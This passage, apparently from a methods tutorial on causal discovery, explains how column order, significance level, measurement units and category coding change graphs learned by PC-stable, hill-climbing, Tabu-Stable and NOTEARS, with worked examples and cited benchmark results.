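The instability also affected estimates of causal effects. Colombo and Maathuis used IDA, which uses all the graphs in the estimated equivalence class to find a lower bound on the size of each gene's effect on every other gene. They ranked the gene pairs by this bound and compared the ranking with experiments in which biologists had deleted 234 genes, one at a time. The ranking was meant to identify the largest tenth of the measured effects.

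A ranking published in 2010, which used the original column order, did better than random guessing (p < 0.001). Under the random orders, some rankings were much better than the published one and others were indistinguishable from guessing. The published p-value was computed for one column order, so it did not reflect this variation.

### Removing the dependence on column order

Colombo and Maathuis propose a separate fix for each stage of the algorithm. The first, PC-stable, changes how the algorithm finds the skeleton. It stores every variable's neighbours before each round and uses those lists until the round ends, so a deletion can't affect the other tests in the same round. In the five-variable example, D still has C on its stored list when the algorithm tests B and D, so both column orders lead to the skeleton with seven connections. That skeleton still lacks the connection between C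 and D, because PC-stable removes the effect of column order but doesn't correct the false test result that removed the connection.

For each possible collider, the second repair replaces the single recorded separating set with every separating set the algorithm finds among the neighbours of the two outer variables. In the ring, it finds three sets for A and C: B alone, D alone, and both together. Under the conservative rule, which Ramsey and colleagues introduced in 2006, the algorithm decides whether the middle variable is a collider only if that variable is in all the sets or in none. B is in two of the three, so the algorithm marks the triple as ambiguous and leaves its lines undirected. Colombo and Maathuis found this rule very cautious and added a majority rule, which leaves a triple ambiguous only if the middle variable is in exactly half of the sets. With this rule, the algorithm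 correctly classifies B as a non-collider.

The third repair deals with conflicting arrows. The algorithm lists all the arrows a rule requires before drawing any, then draws a two-headed edge where two of them conflict. This edge marks only a conflict in PC's output, whereas in FCI's output it stands for a hidden common cause.

| Version | Skeleton | Colliders | Other arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | can vary with column order | can vary | can vary |
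| PC-stable | same for every order | can vary | can vary |
| PC-stable with the conservative or majority rule | same for every order | same | can vary |
| The same with lists and two-headed edges | same for every order | same | same |

Even the last version depends on the sequence in which the software applies the three rules of the final step. Colombo and Maathuis consider this dependence minor and always used the original sequence.

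They tested the repairs on 250 random graphs, each with 1,000 variables, about 1,000 connections, and only 50 rows of data. For each graph they tried 20 column orders and seven values of α between 0.000625 and 0.04. PC found too few connections at almost every α, and PC-stable found even fewer. But PC-stable made fewer errors at every α, because it removed many more false connections than true ones. The conservative and majority rules reduced both the errors in the full graph and their variation between orders, while the two-headed edges made little difference. With 50 variables and 1,000 rows, the skeletons from PC and PC-stable were almost equally accurate, and most of the remaining order dependence was in the arrows. The main concern with few variables and plenty of rows is therefore the direction of the arrows.

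On the yeast data, PC-stable returned 2,086 connections, including all 1,478 that PC had found under every variable order. It left out most of the connections that PC had found under only some orders. Its rankings of causal effects were generally better than PC's and varied less, though three of the 25 random orders still gave very poor rankings.

Adding the conservative or majority rule made the graphs almost identical across orders, but only about 90 of the 2,086 connections still had an arrow, and the rankings were poor as a result. When a line between two genes has no direction, the equivalence class contains a graph in which the arrow runs from the second gene to the first. The first gene has no effect on the second in that graph, so IDA's lower bound for the effect is zero.

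The nearly undirected graph is the less misleading report of which gene acts on which, since the data from the 63 cultures evidently don't determine most directions. A researcher choosing genes for the next experiment is still better off with some ranking than none, and combining PC-stable with stability selection gave the best one.

### What remains in current software

Averin and colleagues, who checked package versions in February 2026, found PC-stable in five widely used packages: bnlearn and pcalg for R, and causal-learn, gCastle and pgmpy for Python. They write that PC-stable "ensures order-independence". Colombo and Maathuis proved this only for the skeleton, so an analyst who relies on the name may wrongly assume that the arrow directions are order-independent too. Kitson and Constantinou (2025) shuffled columns, names and rows 25 times in *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable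 and Tabu-Stable Algorithms*, and the accuracy of bnlearn's PC-stable still varied, with an average standard deviation of 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other test-based algorithms have the same problem. Averin and colleagues note that Grow-Shrink, which first looks for each variable's closest relatives in the graph, can return a different graph if it examines the variables in a different order.

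New methods can also reintroduce order dependence. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) describes a method for graphs that change with some unrecorded circumstance. The method adds its own tests to an algorithm such as PC-stable, and in some cases the order of those tests affects the result. The paper suggests running every relevant order and checking that the results agree, or taking a majority vote. This takes little compute when there are only two relevant orders, as in the paper's simplest case. Running every order of a whole table's columns is impractical, since ten variables already have 3,628,800 orders, so an analyst has to use a random sample. The paper also suggests acting first on the test result with the highest confidence, which removes the dependence on order but requires a trustworthy measure of confidence.

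### The independence test and its significance level

Column order is arbitrary, but an analyst can have good reasons for choosing a particular independence test. Fisher's test assumes that relations are linear and the data normally distributed. If X is distributed symmetrically around zero and Y equals X² plus noise, their correlation is zero, so PC with Fisher's test will usually delete the connection between them in the first round. Adding more rows won't help, but using a test that can detect nonlinear relations will.

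For categorical data, analysts mostly use a chi-squared test or the closely related G² test. Both compare counts within each combination of the fixed variables' values, and the number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. Five fixed variables with three values each have 243 combinations, so a table of 500 rows has an average of about two rows for each. The test then has little power, so PC deletes true connections.

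The significance level, α, is harder to justify. In a single test, α is the chance of a false positive. PC uses the same α in thousands of tests and keeps a connection only if every test of it finds dependence, so α is a poor guide to the error rate of the finished graph. A smaller α generally gives a sparser graph. Mathematicians have proved that PC finds the right CPDAG as the number of rows grows, if α changes suitably with it, but the proof doesn't specify which α to use for a given table.

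The significance level α can also decide the direction of an arrow. Faltenbacher and colleagues give the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which each effect is 0.2, so the correlation between X and Z is about 0.04. With 1,000 rows, Fisher's test at α = 0.01 misses this correlation in about nine samples out of ten. PC then deletes X — Z with an empty separating set and draws the false collider X → Y ← Z. At α = 0.05, this error occurs in about three samples out of four. When the test detects the correlation, PC usually finds that X and Z are independent given Y and correctly returns X — Y — Z.

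Shuffling the columns doesn't reveal the false collider, because every order gives the same graph. The coherence check doesn't reveal it either, because the graph is consistent with every test that PC ran. The conservative and majority rules help because, under them, PC also tests X and Z with Y fixed. It then typically finds two separating sets, one with Y and one without, and marks the triple as ambiguous.

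In *Shaky Structures*, Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025) measured how α affects causal graphs learned from software engineering data. They ran pcalg's version of PC-stable at 999 values of α, from 0.001 to 0.999, and compared each graph with the one learned at 0.001. The average Jaccard index of the arrows was 0.51 for software defect data, 0.27 for software configuration data, and 0.12 for simulated project management data.

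These averages exaggerate the problem. Nine-tenths of the comparisons use an α above 0.1, which few analysts would defend. The graphs learned at those levels are larger, which lowers the index even if they keep every earlier connection. The curve is more informative than its average. For many of the defect data sets, agreement fell most steeply for α between 0.025 and 0.075, a range that includes the customary 0.05.

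For comparison, Hulse and colleagues also kept α at 0.01 and dropped a random tenth of the rows. The index then averaged 0.84 for the defect data, 0.75 for the configurations and 0.64 for project management. The project management tables have 10,000 rows each, while most of the defect tables have a few hundred, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the instability.

A newer approach treats borderline test results as uncertain. Chang and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the test statistics and rerun PC many times. With 63 rows and α = 0.01, a correlation of 0.33 is just large enough for a connection to pass the first test in an ordinary run, but the connection would fail that test in many of the noisy runs. *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery* (2026) uses these runs to build a confidence region, a set of graphs meant to contain the true CPDAG with a stated probability.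 Adding noise doesn't make a linear test suitable for a curved relation.

An analyst with only standard software can run PC-stable on every combination of 25 column orders and three values of α, which takes 75 runs. Colombo and Maathuis needed two to three minutes per run for 1,000 variables on the hardware of the time, so all 75 runs would have taken them about three hours.

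## Variable order when a causal graph is learned by score search

Score-based algorithms give each candidate graph a score for how well it fits the data and search for the graph with the highest score, whereas PC runs separate tests. Column order still matters, because equivalent graphs can have the same score and the software has to choose between them.

### Hill-climbing and its ties

The most widely used score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

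BIC(G) = ln L(G) − k · (ln n) / 2,

where L(G) is the highest likelihood that graph G can give the data, k the number of free parameters and n the number of rows. The second term is a penalty that keeps out arrows which barely improve the fit. For categorical data, many analysts use BDeu, which averages the likelihood over possible parameter values instead of taking the highest. They must then set its equivalent sample size, which determines how much weight the prior assumptions carry.

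Hill-climbing usually starts from a graph with no arrows. At each step it tries every way of adding, deleting or reversing one arrow without creating a loop, and makes the change that raises the score most. It stops when no change raises the score. The result is a local maximum, so a better graph may exist several changes away. Tabu search is a variant that also accepts changes that leave the score the same or lower it slightly, and it keeps a list of recent graphs to avoid returning to them. The bnlearn manual page for both methods, *Score-based structure learning algorithms*, gives a default list length of 10 for Tabu search and no random restarts for hill-climbing.

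BIC and BDeu are score equivalent, meaning they give all graphs in a Markov equivalence class the same score. The two possible directions of the first arrow therefore always tie, since X → Y and Y → X are equivalent. Kitson and Constantinou report that hill-climbing in bnlearn picks the correct direction at every such tie if every cause comes before its effects in the table, and the wrong direction if the order is reversed. The software must therefore draw tied arrows from the earlier column to the later one.

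### A wrong turn with three variables

Suppose Z = X + Y + noise, where X, Y and the noise are independent and each has variance 1. The true graph is the collider X → Z ← Y. An analyst has 1,000 rows, and for simplicity the correlations in the sample match those in the population. With linear relations and normal noise, a new arrow raises the log-likelihood by

−½ ln(1 − r²)

per row, where r is the correlation between the two variables with the existing direct causes of the arrow's target held fixed. Each arrow adds one parameter, so its penalty is (ln 1,000)/2, or about 3.45.

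| New arrow | r² | Gain per row | Gain over 1,000 rows, less the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Z and X, or Z and Y, if its target has no other cause yet | 1/3 | 0.203 | 199.3 |
| Y → Z, if X → Z is already there | 1/2 | 0.347 | 343.1 |
| Between X and Y, if Z already points to the target | 1/4 | 0.144 | 140.4 |

With the columns in the order X, Y, Z, the arrows X → Z and Z → X tie at a gain of 199.3, and the algorithm draws X → Z. Y → Z now gains 343.1, because X already explains part of the variation in Z and Y explains a larger share of what remains. Z → Y would gain only 199.3. The algorithm draws Y → Z, finds no further improvement, and returns the true collider.

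With the order Z, X, Y, the software draws Z → X. Nothing in the graph points to Z yet, so Y → Z and Z → Y tie at 199.3, and column order selects Z → Y. Z is a collider in the true graph, so X and Y are correlated once Z is fixed, and adding X → Y raises the score by another 140.4. The algorithm then stops because no single change raises the score further. Reversing Z → X or X → Y leaves the score unchanged, reversing Z → Y would create a loop, and deleting any arrow lowers the score.

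The collider scores 542.4 above the empty graph, and the three-arrow graph scores 538.9 above it. The two fit the data equally well, so their scores differ only by the penalty for the extra arrow. Tabu search can get from the three-arrow graph to the collider by reversing Z → X, then reversing Z → Y, and then deleting X → Y. Neither reversal changes the score, and the deletion raises it by 3.45.

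Converting the three-arrow graph to a CPDAG doesn't correct it, because the CPDAG still connects X and Y. Anyone who reads the original arrows as causes would also conclude that raising X by 1 lowers Y by 0.5, when it has no effect. Collecting more rows doesn't help either, because the score gains grow in proportion and tied gains stay tied. Of the six column orders, the two that put Z first lead to the wrong graph.

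Kitson and Constantinou (2024), in *Eliminating Variable Order Instability in Greedy Score-Based Structure Learning*, trace the same mistake in the Asia network, a small textbook model of lung disease. Tuberculosis ("tub") and lung cancer ("lung") both cause "either", which records whether a patient has at least one of the two. In alphabetical order, "either" comes before both of its causes. With 10,000 rows, hill-climbing reverses both arrows, drawing either → lung and either → tub, and adds a false arrow from "lung" to "tub".

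### How much accuracy depends on column order

To measure the effect, Kitson and Constantinou generated data from 16 published networks of categorical variables. The smallest had 8 variables and the largest 109. They compared alphabetical order with the best order for breaking ties, which puts causes before effects, and the worst, which is the reverse. Their measure of accuracy is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

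where precision is the share of learned edges that are correct and recall the share of true edges that the algorithm found. They compare CPDAGs, and an edge counts as correct only if its direction, or lack of one, also matches. By this measure the three-arrow graph above scores 0, although it contains both true connections, so a large drop in F1 can come mostly from wrong directions.

For hill-climbing with 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows, the average changes in F1 were:

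| Change | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Column order from worst to best | 0.412 |
| Column order from alphabetical to best | 0.215 |
| 100 times as many rows | 0.161 |
| Score from BIC to BDS, a newer Bayesian score | 0.038 |
| Score from BIC to BDeu | 0.028 |
| Equivalent sample size from 1 to 5 | −0.004 |
| BIC penalty multiplied by 5 | −0.080 |

The paper elsewhere gives the figure for changing from the worst order to the best as 0.394, but an analyst would rarely meet either extreme by chance. The change from alphabetical order to the best is a fairer guide, and on average it still improved accuracy more than a 100-fold increase in rows did. In their 2025 paper on HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable, Kitson and Constantinou used random orders, and the standard deviation of F1 averaged 0.093 for hill-climbing. Two analysts with randomly ordered columns would typically get F1 values about 0.1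 apart.

The effect varies widely between networks. At large sample sizes, the F1 gap between the worst and best column orders exceeded 0.5 for Asia and three other networks, including Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting network with 56 variables. With 10,000 rows of Hailfinder data, the first eight arrows join eight separate pairs, so column order decides the direction of all eight. Networks that produced fewer ties were much less sensitive. Column order also mattered less in small samples. Between 10 and 1,000 rows, switching from the worst to the best order raised F1 by 0.166, while increasing the sample from 10 to 1,000 rows raised it by 0.360.

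The study also covered two hybrid algorithms, MMHC and H2PC, which use independence tests to decide which variables may be connected and then hill-climb within those limits.

| Algorithm | Type | Average change in F1, worst to best order |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | score | 0.412 |
| Tabu | score | 0.278 |
| MMHC | hybrid | 0.261 |
| H2PC | hybrid | 0.256 |
| Grow-Shrink | tests | 0.104 |
| PC-stable | tests | 0.036 |
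| Inter-IAMB | tests | 0.021 |

Kitson and Constantinou suggest that Tabu is less sensitive than hill-climbing because it undoes some wrong arrows late in the search, as it can in the three-variable example. The figures for the test-based algorithms may be too low, because the best and worst orders were chosen based on how hill-climbing breaks ties, and other orders might affect independence tests more.

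Column order also changed which algorithm scored best. With the best order, hill-climbing beat all six other algorithms and led PC-stable by 0.222. With the worst order, PC-stable led hill-climbing by 0.158, and over ten random orders the two were almost level. This matters for published comparisons because software often supplies the benchmark networks with their variables in causal order. bnlearn's *Permuting columns when computing arc strength via bootstrap resampling* warns that data generated from these networks inherit that order. A benchmark that doesn't shuffle the columns therefore tests hill-climbing under its most favourable conditions.

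### Taking the order from the data

HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable break ties with an order of their own, which they calculate from the data:

1. Score each variable as if it had no causes, and sort the variables by that score.
2. If two variables tie, compare their average scores with each other variable in turn as the only cause. For categorical variables, settle any remaining tie by the counts of their values.
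3. Run hill-climbing twice, breaking ties once by this order and once by its reverse.
4. Keep the higher-scoring of the two graphs, and list its variables so that every arrow runs from an earlier one to a later one.
5. Start the main search from an empty graph and use this list whenever two directions tie.

In the three-variable example, Z has three times the variance of X or Y, so sorting puts it at one end of the list. Hill-climbing then finds the collider with one sort direction and the three-arrow graph with the other. The collider scores 3.45 higher, so the algorithm returns the correct graph for every column order.

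Kitson and Constantinou tested Tabu-Stable and HC-Stable on data sets of 100 to 100,000 rows from 17 categorical networks, using the same 25 shuffles as for PC-stable. Average F1 rose from 0.443 with Tabu to 0.498 with Tabu-Stable, and from 0.384 with hill-climbing to 0.451 with HC-Stable. The standard deviation of F1 across shuffles fell to about 0.003 for both stable versions. The remaining variation came from pairs of columns with identical values, which no algorithm can tell apart from the data alone, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded data sets with such pairs.

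PC-stable's standard deviation of 0.037 comes from that restricted comparison. On the categorical networks, its average number of connections per variable didn't change across shuffles. This is consistent with Colombo and Maathuis's proof that its skeleton doesn't depend on variable order, though different skeletons can have the same number of connections. About 13% of its finished runs on categorical networks and 28% on continuous ones returned a mixture of arrows and lines that no causal graph can satisfy. For a given network and sample size, some shuffles typically produced a usable graph and others didn't.

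FGES, a fast version of the GES algorithm, which searches over equivalence classes, was almost stable, with a standard deviation of 0.002. In the three-variable example, such a search begins with the undirected edge X — Z, so it doesn't have to choose a direction before it considers Y and can move directly to the collider.

### Whether a fixed order removes the error

HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable nearly always satisfy the relabelling condition, because each variable keeps its place in their order when someone rearranges the columns. But the order adds no evidence about causation. In the earlier table of 100 rows, X and Y could be swapped without changing the data. They tie at every stage of the sorting, although their columns aren't identical, so HC-Stable falls back on column order. This does no harm if the analyst reports the CPDAG, which has an undirected edge between X and Y in either case.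 But reporting the CPDAG can't correct an error that led the search into a different equivalence class, and a fixed order may repeat that error every time.

The 2025 results show that stability does not guarantee accuracy. Sorting the variables from high to low score, without trying the reverse order, made Tabu almost perfectly stable on the categorical networks, but its average F1 was 0.424, slightly below the 0.443 of ordinary Tabu with shuffled columns. The reverse order was just as stable and reached 0.478. Most of the improvement in Tabu-Stable therefore comes from trying more than one order and keeping the better-scoring graph, which an analyst can also do with ordinary Tabu by shuffling the columns several times.

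Only the stability carried over to continuous variables, although Kitson and Constantinou expected in their 2024 paper that the other results would too. On seven continuous networks, Tabu-Stable had a standard deviation of zero and a better average BIC than Tabu, but a lower average F1 (0.528 against 0.562). On all seven, its graphs had a better BIC than the true graph. With continuous data, the initial sort also depends on each variable's variance, and therefore on its units, which the shuffles didn't change.

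Rerunning Tabu-Stable with shuffled columns will almost always give a flip rate of zero, even if the graph is wrong. An analyst who uses Tabu-Stable should therefore also run ordinary hill-climbing or Tabu under perhaps 25 column orders and report which arrows change. If any of those runs finds a higher-scoring graph, the Tabu-Stable graph was only a local maximum. This may well happen on Barley, a network about weed control, where ordinary Tabu had a better average score than Tabu-Stable.

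### Averaging over graphs

An analyst can average the learned graphs over many column orders instead of fixing one. In the three-variable example, the false connection between X and Y appears under two of the six orders and X → Z under four, so keeping only the connections that appear under more than half of the orders gives the true collider. In the symmetrical table of 100 rows, each direction appears under one of the two orders, so the average correctly gives them equal weight.

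bnlearn tested this with Tabu on data from nine networks. It averaged 100 graphs learned with the columns in one fixed order and another 100 learned with a new column order each time. On all nine networks the second average was closer to the true graph much more often than it was further away, though for some the improvement was small. The page describes the 100 data sets as bootstrap samples, but its code draws every row exactly once, which only changes the order of the rows. The test is therefore really a comparison between one column order and an average over 100, on the same data.

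Bayesian model averaging measures the evidence for an arrow by weighting each graph by its probability given the data. How often the arrow appears across column orders does not measure that evidence. If two graphs are equally probable before seeing the data, the ratio of their probabilities afterwards is roughly e raised to the difference in BIC. In the example, that is e^3.45, or about 32 to 1 in favour of the collider over any one three-arrow graph.

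The six three-arrow graphs, however, all belong to one equivalence class, while the collider is alone in its class. If every graph starts with the same probability, the collider ends up with 84% and the other six share 16%. If every class starts with the same probability, the split is 97% to 3%. *Effective and efficient structure learning with pruning and model averaging strategies* (Constantinou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1996 argument by Madigan and colleagues that analysts should average over CPDAGs rather than individual graphs. Analysts who average should report which of the two they used.

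With ten variables there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, too many to list. *Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC* (Eaton and Murphy, 2012) describes a way to calculate the exact probability of each edge without listing the graphs, but the time and memory required grow exponentially with the number of variables. For larger problems, software samples graphs at random, visiting the more probable ones more often.

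One common sampler moves between causal orders of the variables, which are unrelated to the order of the columns in the data. It is biased towards graphs that fit several causal orders. For example, the collider fits both X, Y, Z and Y, X, Z, while each three-arrow graph fits only one order. The sampler in *Partition MCMC for inference on acyclic digraphs* (2015) avoids this bias but takes longer to converge. *Bayesian structure learning and sampling of Bayesian networks* (2021) suggests that the bias may matter little in practice, because averages from the simpler sampler came very close to the true graphs in simulations.

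### Exact search

Exact algorithms are guaranteed to find the highest-scoring graph, sometimes only among graphs that limit the number of direct causes per variable. In the three-variable example, an exact search returns the collider for every column order. If several graphs tie for the top score, the search may still need a rule for choosing one, but reporting the CPDAG makes that choice unnecessary when the tied graphs are equivalent.

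In *Embracing Discrete Search*, Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) put the practical limit for exact search at roughly 30 variables. For larger problems they introduce FLOP, which repeatedly alters the best causal order found so far and searches again from there. They simulated linear data from the structure of Alarm, a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables. With 1,000 rows, FLOP found the correct CPDAG in 2% of data sets without restarts and in 82% with 100 restarts. In these simulations, most of a single search's errors came from stopping at a local maximum.

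More searching can't correct an error in the score. On dense graphs with 25 variables and 50,000 rows, exact search returned the correct CPDAG in only 58% of cases, and FLOP with 500 restarts in 56%. On another type of graph, with 50 variables and 1,000 rows, FLOP with 100 restarts found a graph that scored at least as well as the true one in 94% of cases but recovered the correct CPDAG in only 10%. Column order can't explain these failures. In most of them, the search found a graph with a BIC score at least as good as the true graph's, so the analyst would need more data, a different score or outside knowledge to do better.

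## Units, codes and names of variables

For linear relations with normal noise, the BIC score from the previous section is equal for X → Y and Y → X, whatever the units. Many newer algorithms instead use least squares, which adds up the variance that a graph leaves unexplained in each variable. Equivalent graphs such as these two can then have different scores, and changing the units can change which one scores best. The codes an analyst gives to categories also affect the learned graph, as do column names if the analyst asks a language model for the graph.

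### How a change of units reverses an arrow

Suppose X has variance 1 and Y = X + noise, where the noise has variance 1, so Y has variance 2. In the graph X → Y, nothing explains X, so the loss is X's full variance of 1 plus the noise variance of 1, or 2 in total. In Y → X, the loss is Y's full variance of 2 plus the 0.5 of X's variance not explained by Y, or 2.5 in total. Recording Y in units ten times larger divides its variance by 100.

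| Units | Loss of X → Y | Loss of Y → X | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | X → Y |
| Y divided by 10 | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 | 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52 | Y → X |
| Both variables standardised | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | tie |

Standardising rescales every variable to mean 0 and variance 1. It produces a tie here, so something other than the data, such as column order, has to determine the direction.

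The difference between the first two losses is always r²(Var X − Var Y), where r is the correlation. With two variables, least squares therefore draws the arrow from the lower variance to the higher, as Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) point out in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* BIC avoids this by adding the logarithms of the unexplained variances. In the original units, the sums are ln 1 + ln 1 = 0 for X → Y and ln 2 + ln 0.5 = 0 for Y → X, and dividing Y by 10 subtracts ln 100 from both sums. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) proves that, for linear models with normal noise, rescaling the data doesn't change which graph has the best likelihood-based score.

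Scale can still be evidence about direction. Peters and Bühlmann proved in 2014 that data from a linear model with normal noise determine the whole causal graph, not just its equivalence class, if every variable's noise has the same variance. The example meets this condition in its original units, where the true graph has the lower loss. After the division, the noise variances are 1 and 0.01, so the condition no longer holds.

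Noise here means everything that affects a variable apart from its measured causes, so measuring every variable with the same instrument doesn't make the noise equal. Neither does using the same unit. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the dart's distance from the target may well vary less than the player's distance from the board.

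### Varsortability and NOTEARS

The best-known algorithm that uses least squares is NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018. It doesn't add or delete one arrow at a time. It adjusts a whole matrix W of effect sizes by continuous optimisation, subject to the condition

tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0,

where d is the number of variables and W ∘ W squares each entry. The left side is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. For two variables with an effect a in one direction and b in the other, it equals 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. Duong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints*, list several later methods that also use least squares.

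NOTEARS did very well on simulated data. Reisach and colleagues suspected that the variances in the simulations revealed the causal order, and they defined varsortability to measure this. Varsortability is the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. Ties count as half, and several paths of the same length between two variables count once. In a chain X → Y → Z with variances 1, 3 and 2, variance rises from X to Y and from X to Z but falls from Y to Z, so varsortability is 2/3. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that variance doesn't help to find it.

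In common simulations of linear data, average varsortability was between 0.97 and 1.00, depending on the type of graph and noise. In non-linear simulations it was between 0.71 and 0.97. Varsortability is high because researchers usually draw effect sizes at random, positive or negative, with magnitudes between 0.5 and 2. Two-thirds of these magnitudes exceed 1, and an effect that large normally passes on more variance than the cause had. The affected variable's own noise then adds more.

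Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple algorithm, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, with a penalty that removes weak connections. On the raw simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a related method that uses likelihood. After standardisation, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse. The version that allows unequal noise improved, though it had done poorly on the raw data. PC and FGES don't have this sensitivity to scale, because their tests and scores don't depend on units.

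The same shortcut exists in simulated time series. In a benchmark that *Composable Causality* (2026) describes, varsortability averaged 0.93. Sorting by variance reached an F1 of 0.93, against 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, a time-series version of NOTEARS. Standardising changed results noticeably in six of the benchmark's nine kinds of data, most in seasonal series, where F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.46. It had no effect on three methods whose results don't depend on scale.

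Evidence on varsortability in real data is thin and mixed. Reisach and colleagues found a value of 0.57, close to the uninformative 0.5, on a well-known set of protein measurements from human cells. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites two real time-series data sets with varsortability at opposite extremes, one of river flows and one from a laboratory device. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) reports low varsortability for real-world networks from the bnlearn package. An analyst therefore can't assume that variance increases from causes to effects.

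The threshold used with NOTEARS also makes its result depend on units. Researchers usually delete every arrow whose estimated effect is below 0.3. In the two-variable example, the effect of X on Y is 1, but dividing Y by 10 reduces it to 0.1, so the threshold would remove the true arrow even if the optimisation had found it. The false arrow Y → X has an estimated effect of 5 in the new units, so the threshold would keep it.

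### What standardising leaves behind

Standardising removes the differences in variance but leaves the correlations unchanged, and the correlations can also reveal the causal order. An example is a chain of four variables in which every effect is 1 and all noise has variance 1.

| Variable | Variance | Correlation with its cause | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | – | 0.50 |
| X₂ | 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
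| X₃ | 3 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| X₄ | 4 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

R² is the share of a variable's variance that all the other variables together can explain. Variance builds up along the chain while the noise stays the same, so noise makes up a smaller share of each successive variable and R² rises. The last variable is an exception because it has no effects of its own to help predict it.

*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) defines R²-sortability as varsortability with R² in place of variance. Of the six paths in the chain, four run from lower to higher R², one connects variables with equal R² and one runs from higher to lower. Counting the tie as half, R²-sortability is 4.5/6 = 0.75. Standardising the variables lowers varsortability from 1 to 0.5 but leaves R²-sortability at 0.75.

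In simulations with 20 variables and 1,000 standardised rows, sorting by R² beat PC and matched or beat FGES when R²-sortability was close to 1. In graphs where a few variables have very many connections, it beat both at all but the lowest R²-sortability values. The effect sizes in these simulations were only between 0.5 and 1. The paper also proves that R² approaches 1 as chains get longer if the average logarithm of the effect sizes is above zero. That average is about 0.16 for the usual range of 0.5 to 2, so the standard simulations meet the condition.

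This kind of information can even separate equivalent graphs, such as a chain and its reverse. Reisach and colleagues (2021) guessed the direction of simulated chains by assuming that correlations grow from causes to effects. On standardised data with the usual effect sizes, they were right for 73% of three-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains. With effects between 0.1 and 0.9, they were right for only 56% of chains of either length. The simulation's rule for drawing effect sizes is therefore an additional assumption, which few analysts of real data could justify.

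### Repairs to the simulations

Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, standardise each variable during the simulation, before it affects any other variable. In the chain above, every cause then has variance 1, so neighbouring variables have a correlation of 0.71 wherever they are in the chain. In their experiments, R²-sortability stayed close to 0.5 for commonly used graphs.

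They also prove that ordinary standardising can leave information about the directions of effects in the correlations. Suppose that all noise variances are equal before standardising, every effect is larger than 1 in size, and the skeleton contains no loops. Anyone who knows this can use the correlations to direct all but at most one of the lines in each undirected part of the CPDAG. With their own simulation method and normal noise, knowing the effect sizes doesn't help to direct any of those lines.

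*Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) adapts a method for generating random correlation matrices. The resulting simulated data had lower R²-sortability overall than data from two other simulators.

These repairs make simulations a fairer test if real data lack such patterns, which is an open question. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) suggests that researchers could instead state varsortability as an assumption that makes the causal graph identifiable. An analyst who relied on this assumption would have to defend their choice of units.

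### Why NOTEARS fails on standardised data

Researchers who develop these algorithms dispute the explanation. *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (Ng, Huang and Zhang, 2023) gives a three-variable example in which varsortability is 1 but a wrong graph has a lower least-squares loss than the true one. The noise variances are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The true graph has a loss of 2, and reversing one of its three arrows lowers the loss to 1.92. NOTEARS returned the wrong graph in all 100 simulations, each with a million rows.

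High varsortability is therefore not enough to make NOTEARS succeed. The example is still consistent with the main claim of Reisach and colleagues, that varsortability helps explain NOTEARS's success on the usual benchmarks.

Ng and colleagues' second argument is more persuasive. They argue that poor results are to be expected after standardising because it breaks an assumption of the method. NOTEARS uses least squares, which is guaranteed to find the true graph only if the noise variances are nearly equal, and standardising makes them unequal. In the chain of four variables, the noise variances are all 1 before standardising and 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 after it, so the largest is four times the smallest. In simulated graphs with 50 variables and many connections, this ratio averaged about 2,079.

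Ng and colleagues attribute the poor results of the GOLEM version that allows unequal noise to its search. On raw data with a varsortability of 0.97, its graphs were at an average distance of 120 from the true CPDAG, compared with 1.6 for PC's graphs and 50 for an empty graph. When the search started from the graph that FGES had found, GOLEM did about as well as FGES, whether or not the data were standardised. The score was therefore usable, but the optimisation got stuck in poor local solutions when it started from an empty graph.

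Ormaniec and colleagues tested the explanations separately. They built data sets with a varsortability of about 0.99 and noise variances copied from either ordinary standardised data or data generated by their own method. NOTEARS did better with the second kind, where the noise variances were less unequal. It also did better on data from their method than on ordinary standardised data, although variance does not indicate the causal order in either. Unequal noise variances therefore explain at least part of the failure.

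Both sides' results lead to the same advice for applied work. An analyst who can justify assuming equal noise variances in particular units should use NOTEARS in those units and state the assumption. Anyone else should use a score that doesn't depend on units, because standardising only replaces one choice of units with another. A quick check for dependence on units is to rerun the algorithm with one variable in different units and see whether any arrow changes.

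### Binning a variable and merging categories

Analysts often turn a continuous variable into a few categories, for example because their software accepts only categorical data. This can mislead PC if, in the first section's chain X → Y → Z with neighbouring correlations of 0.5, the analyst records only whether Y is above or below its median. Y still varies within each half, and X and Z vary with it, so X and Z have a correlation of about 0.11 within each half. With 1,000 rows, Fisher's test statistic is then about 3.4, above the cut-off of 2.58, and PC will usually draw a false connection between X and Z.

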